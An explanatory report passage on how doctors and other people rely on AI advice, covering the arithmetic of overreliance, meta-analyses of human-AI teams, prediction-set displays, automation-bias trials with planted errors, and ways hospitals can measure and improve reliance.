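In these experiments, "human judgement" means the answers of particular people under particular conditions. Reznik and colleagues recruited Americans aged 18 to 50 whose first language was English, and gave them unlimited time. Even these people disagreed enough that a model giving one answer per image could have matched at most about 88 per cent of their individual choices.

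Some of that variation is consistent enough to study. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) starts from the idea that people will also disagree about images on the border between a neural network's categories. It reports matching networks to individual differences using limited data on each person's choices. A developer could therefore align a model with one radiologist instead of the average of ten, but the model would also reproduce her mistakes.

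The choice of people matters more when there is no correct answer to check against. In *An investigation of supervised machine learning models for predicting drivers' ethical decisions*, Singh, Murzello and colleagues studied encounters between automated vehicles and pedestrians. To build models that predict people's decisions under different amounts of time pressure, they showed clips from a driving simulator to 204 North Americans, some aged 18 to 30 and the others 65 or over. Anyone who wanted a car to decide as people do would have to specify which age group they meant and how much time those people had.

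Distraction raises the same problem. Suppose 70 of 100 drivers would brake in some situation when they can concentrate, but only 40 would while trying to remember a list of numbers. A model that always brakes matches the majority of drivers when they can concentrate, but not when they are distracted. Which answers the developer should use depends on what the model is for. If it predicts what other drivers will do, the developer should include the distracted answers too, because real drivers are often distracted. If it decides what the car itself does, the answers people give when they can concentrate are a better standard, because the drivers would probably stand by them afterwards.

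A hospital faces a milder version of this choice when it trains a detector on radiologists' readings. A radiologist at the end of a night shift may read a scan differently from a rested specialist, and the detector will learn from whichever readings the hospital supplies. Where confirmed diagnoses exist, they show which reading is correct. Where they don't, the hospital should record who made each reading and under what conditions, so that it can later check whether it trained the detector on expert judgement or on mistakes caused by fatigue.

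## Whether people act well on a machine's advice and warnings

However a hospital trains its detector, a doctor usually makes the final decision. A tested range, a confidence score or a referral protects a patient only if it helps the doctor decide better. She may ignore a good warning, or accept an answer she would have rejected if she had read the X-ray alone.

### Following advice and overruling it

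Appropriate reliance means following a machine's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer when the person could have done better, and underreliance is rejecting a right answer.

Suppose a detector is right about 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor working alone is right about 80. Each image shows either disease or no disease, so overruling a wrong answer always gives the right one. With the detector's advice, she might decide as follows:

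| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right (90 patients) | 81 right decisions | 9 wrong decisions (underreliance) |
| Detector wrong (10 patients) | 6 wrong decisions (overreliance) | 4 right decisions |

Together, the doctor and the detector are right about 85 of 100 patients, which is better than the doctor alone but worse than the detector alone. Of the 15 errors, 9 come from underreliance, when the doctor rejects a right answer, and 6 come from accepting a wrong one. She rejects only one right answer in ten and accepts six wrong answers in ten, which makes her look too trusting, but underreliance still causes more errors because the detector gives 90 right answers and only 10 wrong ones.

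If a is the detector's accuracy, f the share of its right answers that she follows, and c the share of its wrong answers that she corrects, the accuracy of the pair is

a·f + (1 − a)·c

This is higher than a only if

(1 − a)·c > a·(1 − f)

To improve on the detector, she has to correct more errors than she introduces. If she corrects 4 of its 10 errors, she can reject at most 3 of its 90 right answers. This gets harder as detectors improve. When the detector is right 99 per cent of the time, rejecting more than about one right answer in a hundred makes the pair less accurate than the detector alone, even if she catches every error.

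Strictly, the six accepted errors count as overreliance only if she would have read those images correctly by herself. A hospital can't tell unless it knows what she thought before she saw the advice.

### How pairs compare with their better member

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone, and both together. To compare different kinds of score, the paper uses Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

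People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (see table).

| Experiments | g compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant.

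One of the experiments used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73 per cent accurate, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was again 73 per cent accurate, but people alone reached 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent, so people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. Even so, the advice helped people more on the task they were worse at, raising their accuracy by 14 points on the reviews and 9 on the birds. Across the experiments, people also tended to gain more when the AI was better than they were.

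The averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital, because almost all of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but compatible with no effect. The analysis is therefore much better evidence about advice than about dividing work as in CoDoC or MASAI. Where law or safety requires a person to decide, the comparison with people working alone may matter more.

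In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. They used AI agents to find, read and analyse the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), so the problem apparently persists with more capable systems.

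Pairs did better when they divided the work, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. The automated method could also have introduced errors, since the team checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

### Showing people the machine's uncertainty

A doctor who could see when a model was unsure might overrule its correct answers less often. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with 450 paid participants. The tasks were to name objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for about a fifth of a second, to identify the emotion in Reddit comments, and to classify names in sentences from Wikipedia. Some participants got no help, some saw the model's three most likely answers, and others saw a prediction set, which was longer when the model was less certain. Both kinds of list contained the right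 answer about equally often, so any advantage of the sets over the three-answer lists had to come from their varying length.

On all three tasks, participants given prediction sets were more accurate than those given three answers, with medium-sized effects. On the Reddit comments, accuracy was 59.1 per cent with prediction sets and 55.4 per cent with three answers. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer. In a follow-up with slightly longer sets, accuracy on the comments fell to 56.9 per cent, although a fall of that size could be due to chance.

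But the model's top answer was right for 67.2 per cent of the comments, so participants would have done better by always accepting it. The same was true of the names. Participants beat the model only on the photographs. They also saw the correct answer after each decision, which doctors seldom do.

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared prediction sets with the more common display, which shows the model's top answer and its confidence in that answer. The experiment above didn't make this comparison. In the 2024 study, 600 people each labelled 16 ImageNet photographs, 12 of which had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost. The table gives people's accuracy on the altered photographs that were hard for the model.

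| What people saw | Photographs with shorter sets (average 30 answers) | Photographs with longer sets (average 91 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| Top answer with confidence | 16.9% | 40.9% |
| Ten answers with confidence | 36.3% | 30.1% |
| Prediction set | 45.1% | 51.1% |

People did worse with a single answer and a confidence score than with no advice, because both the answer and the score were often wrong under these conditions. Prediction sets helped considerably with the first group of photographs. They made no difference with the second, where Zhang and colleagues suggest it might be better to withhold the predictions. On easy altered photographs, however, people were right more often with the top answer (89.6 per cent) than with a set (79.5 per cent).

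The sets did well on hard photographs partly because they grew long enough to still include the right answer in most cases. Sets don't always do this. Lawal and colleagues found that the share of sets containing the right answer often collapsed when engineering data moved outside the familiar range. People also don't always choose the right answer when the set includes it. When people with sets mislabelled an unaltered photograph, the right answer was in the set 60 per cent of the time.

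*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. If a doctor has calibrated probabilities and knows how harmful each mistake would be, she can work out which decision has the lowest expected harm. If she has only a set that contains pneumonia and Covid-19, she can't tell whether their probabilities are 50 and 45 per cent or 90 and 5, and the best treatment might be different in each case.

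### Explanations

A doctor could also use the model's reasons to judge whether its answer is sound. In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference on average. In the 2026 analysis, AI systems that explained their answers improved people's results more than systems that didn't. This doesn't prove that explanations improve judgement, because results would also improve if explanations merely made people accept more advice, right or wrong, from an AI that was better than they were.

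Experiments with misleading answers are more informative. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered first on their own, again after seeing a language model's response, and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce this effect. The estimate is very imprecise, with an odds ratio from about 6 to nearly 5,900. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, reaches a similar conclusion from other research and adds that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to a machine more when its answer is hard to check, so an explanation may be most useful if it makes checking easier.

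### Experts given wrong advice

Most participants in the display experiments were members of the public. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on specialists by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale for signs of cancer. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

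| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the drop in accuracy comes from losing helpful advice, because the comparison is with mammograms for which the suggestion was right. The researchers also chose the error rate, so the figures don't measure how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

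The EU's AI Act calls for the people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of the danger of relying on them too much, but awareness may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a randomized trial, run in the summer of 2025, of 44 physicians from Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

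In one trial, physicians offered ChatGPT advice that contained errors in half of the cases scored 73.3 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for those offered error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The loss on the cases with faulty advice was probably about twice as large, because the advice on the other half was sound. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians offered faulty advice would have done better with none.

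Two trials of working systems are more reassuring. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of responses from AMIE, a medical language model. They usually recognised the hallucinations and called many of them mild. Cardiologists using the model also made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5 per cent figure excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists failed to notice.

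*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier could hardly tell whether a note came from a consultation with the chatbot or without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a doctor can occasionally accept a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot and still write notes that are much the same overall.

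Both trials measured what happened with the errors a system actually made, while the experiments planted errors to see what happens when a serious one occurs. A hospital needs to know both, because a system that rarely makes serious errors may be worth using even if doctors seldom catch them.

### Why experience may not correct trust

A doctor who overrules a machine's recommendation to take a biopsy often never finds out whether the machine was right. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan use a mathematical model to show how this can distort her trust in the machine as she learns from experience.

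In the model, the doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better or worse than she is. She learns the true diagnosis only when she acts, for example by taking a biopsy, and then updates her belief:

new odds = old odds × P(advice | truth, better machine) / P(advice | truth, worse machine)

Suppose a doctor is right for 80 per cent of patients, and her machine is either a better kind that is right for 90 per cent or a worse kind that is right for 70 per cent. In each case, accuracy is the same for sick and healthy patients. Each right answer she observes multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each wrong answer divides those odds by 0.3/0.1, or 3.

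Suppose the machine is the better kind and 100 of 1,000 patients are sick. She takes a biopsy only when the machine recommends one. It correctly flags 90 sick patients and wrongly flags 90 healthy ones. Half of the answers she can check are wrong, so she concludes that she has the worse machine. She never learns that it correctly cleared 810 healthy patients. If she had seen all 1,000 outcomes, she would have counted 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones and reached the opposite conclusion.

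As her trust falls, she starts to rely on her own judgement and biopsies the patients she herself suspects. The machine no longer determines which cases she checks, so she sees a fairer sample of its answers and her trust recovers. She then follows it again, and her trust falls again. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, this hesitation can last forever. ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, notes that people may therefore keep overruling a machine without any inherent mistrust of machines.

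The opposite mistake is possible when the disease is common. If 800 of 1,000 patients are sick, the worse machine correctly flags 560 of them and wrongly flags 60 healthy patients. About 90 per cent of the flags she checks are right, as she would expect from the better machine. She doesn't learn about the 240 sick patients it missed, so she may become certain that the machine is better than she is when it is actually worse.

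These results depend on the doctor learning only from the cases she checks. A statistician could correct for how those cases were selected by working out how many false alarms each kind of machine would produce. Few doctors are likely to do this from memory, but a hospital could do it for them.

### Remedies

The most direct evidence concerns case-by-case warnings. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomized trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious, deliberate errors in three cases. Unlike in the earlier trial, both groups received the faulty advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating was the average of assessments by three language models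 from different families.

The physicians with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Since they received both kinds of information, the result doesn't show which kind helped. Other models may also detect planted errors more easily than natural ones. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the warning system would show a green light and make matters worse.

Another option is to limit what people can choose. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which some participants had to pick an answer from the prediction set, while others could choose any of 16 labels. The restriction tended to improve accuracy when the model was well calibrated. In a hospital, however, the restriction would prevent a doctor from giving the right diagnosis whenever the set omitted it, which is when her independent judgement is most valuable.

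Recording a first opinion before showing the advice is less restrictive. The study of rare blood diseases suggests that this doesn't fully protect doctors, because biased responses still affected them after they had given their own answers. The study didn't test whether they would have done worse if they had seen the advice first.

A recorded opinion is still useful for measuring reliance. Suppose a doctor's first answers differ from the detector's in 100 of 1,000 cases, and later diagnoses show that the detector was right in 70 of them. If she had always accepted the detector's answer, she would have corrected 70 wrong answers and changed 30 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 40. If she instead changed 60 wrong answers and 10 right ones, her net gain was 50, so the pair did better than either alone. Without a record of her first answers, the hospital couldn't separate her contribution from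 the detector's.

The same record can help with biased learning. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who acts only on her own judgement, but notes what the machine would have advised, eventually reaches the correct belief about the machine. A hospital could therefore run a new detector silently for a trial period. The proof assumes that the doctor and the machine make errors independently, so the comparison could mislead if the same images confuse both.

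Once the detector is in use, the hospital can check the outcomes of a random sample of the untreated patients. In the rare-disease example, the better machine cleared 820 patients, 10 of whom were sick, so a random check of 100 would find about one sick patient. That rate implies about eight missed patients among the 820, which together with the 90 false alarms gives an estimated accuracy of about 90 per cent. Even if 5 per cent of the cleared patients were actually sick, which is near the highest rate consistent with such a sample, the machine would be right about 87 per cent of all patients, compared with the doctor's 80.

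Doctors can't justify random biopsies on people who seem healthy, but later medical records can serve the same purpose, as the count of interval cancers did in MASAI. The argument for such checks is mathematical, though. A trial would be needed to show whether doctors who saw the results would follow good advice more often and bad advice less.
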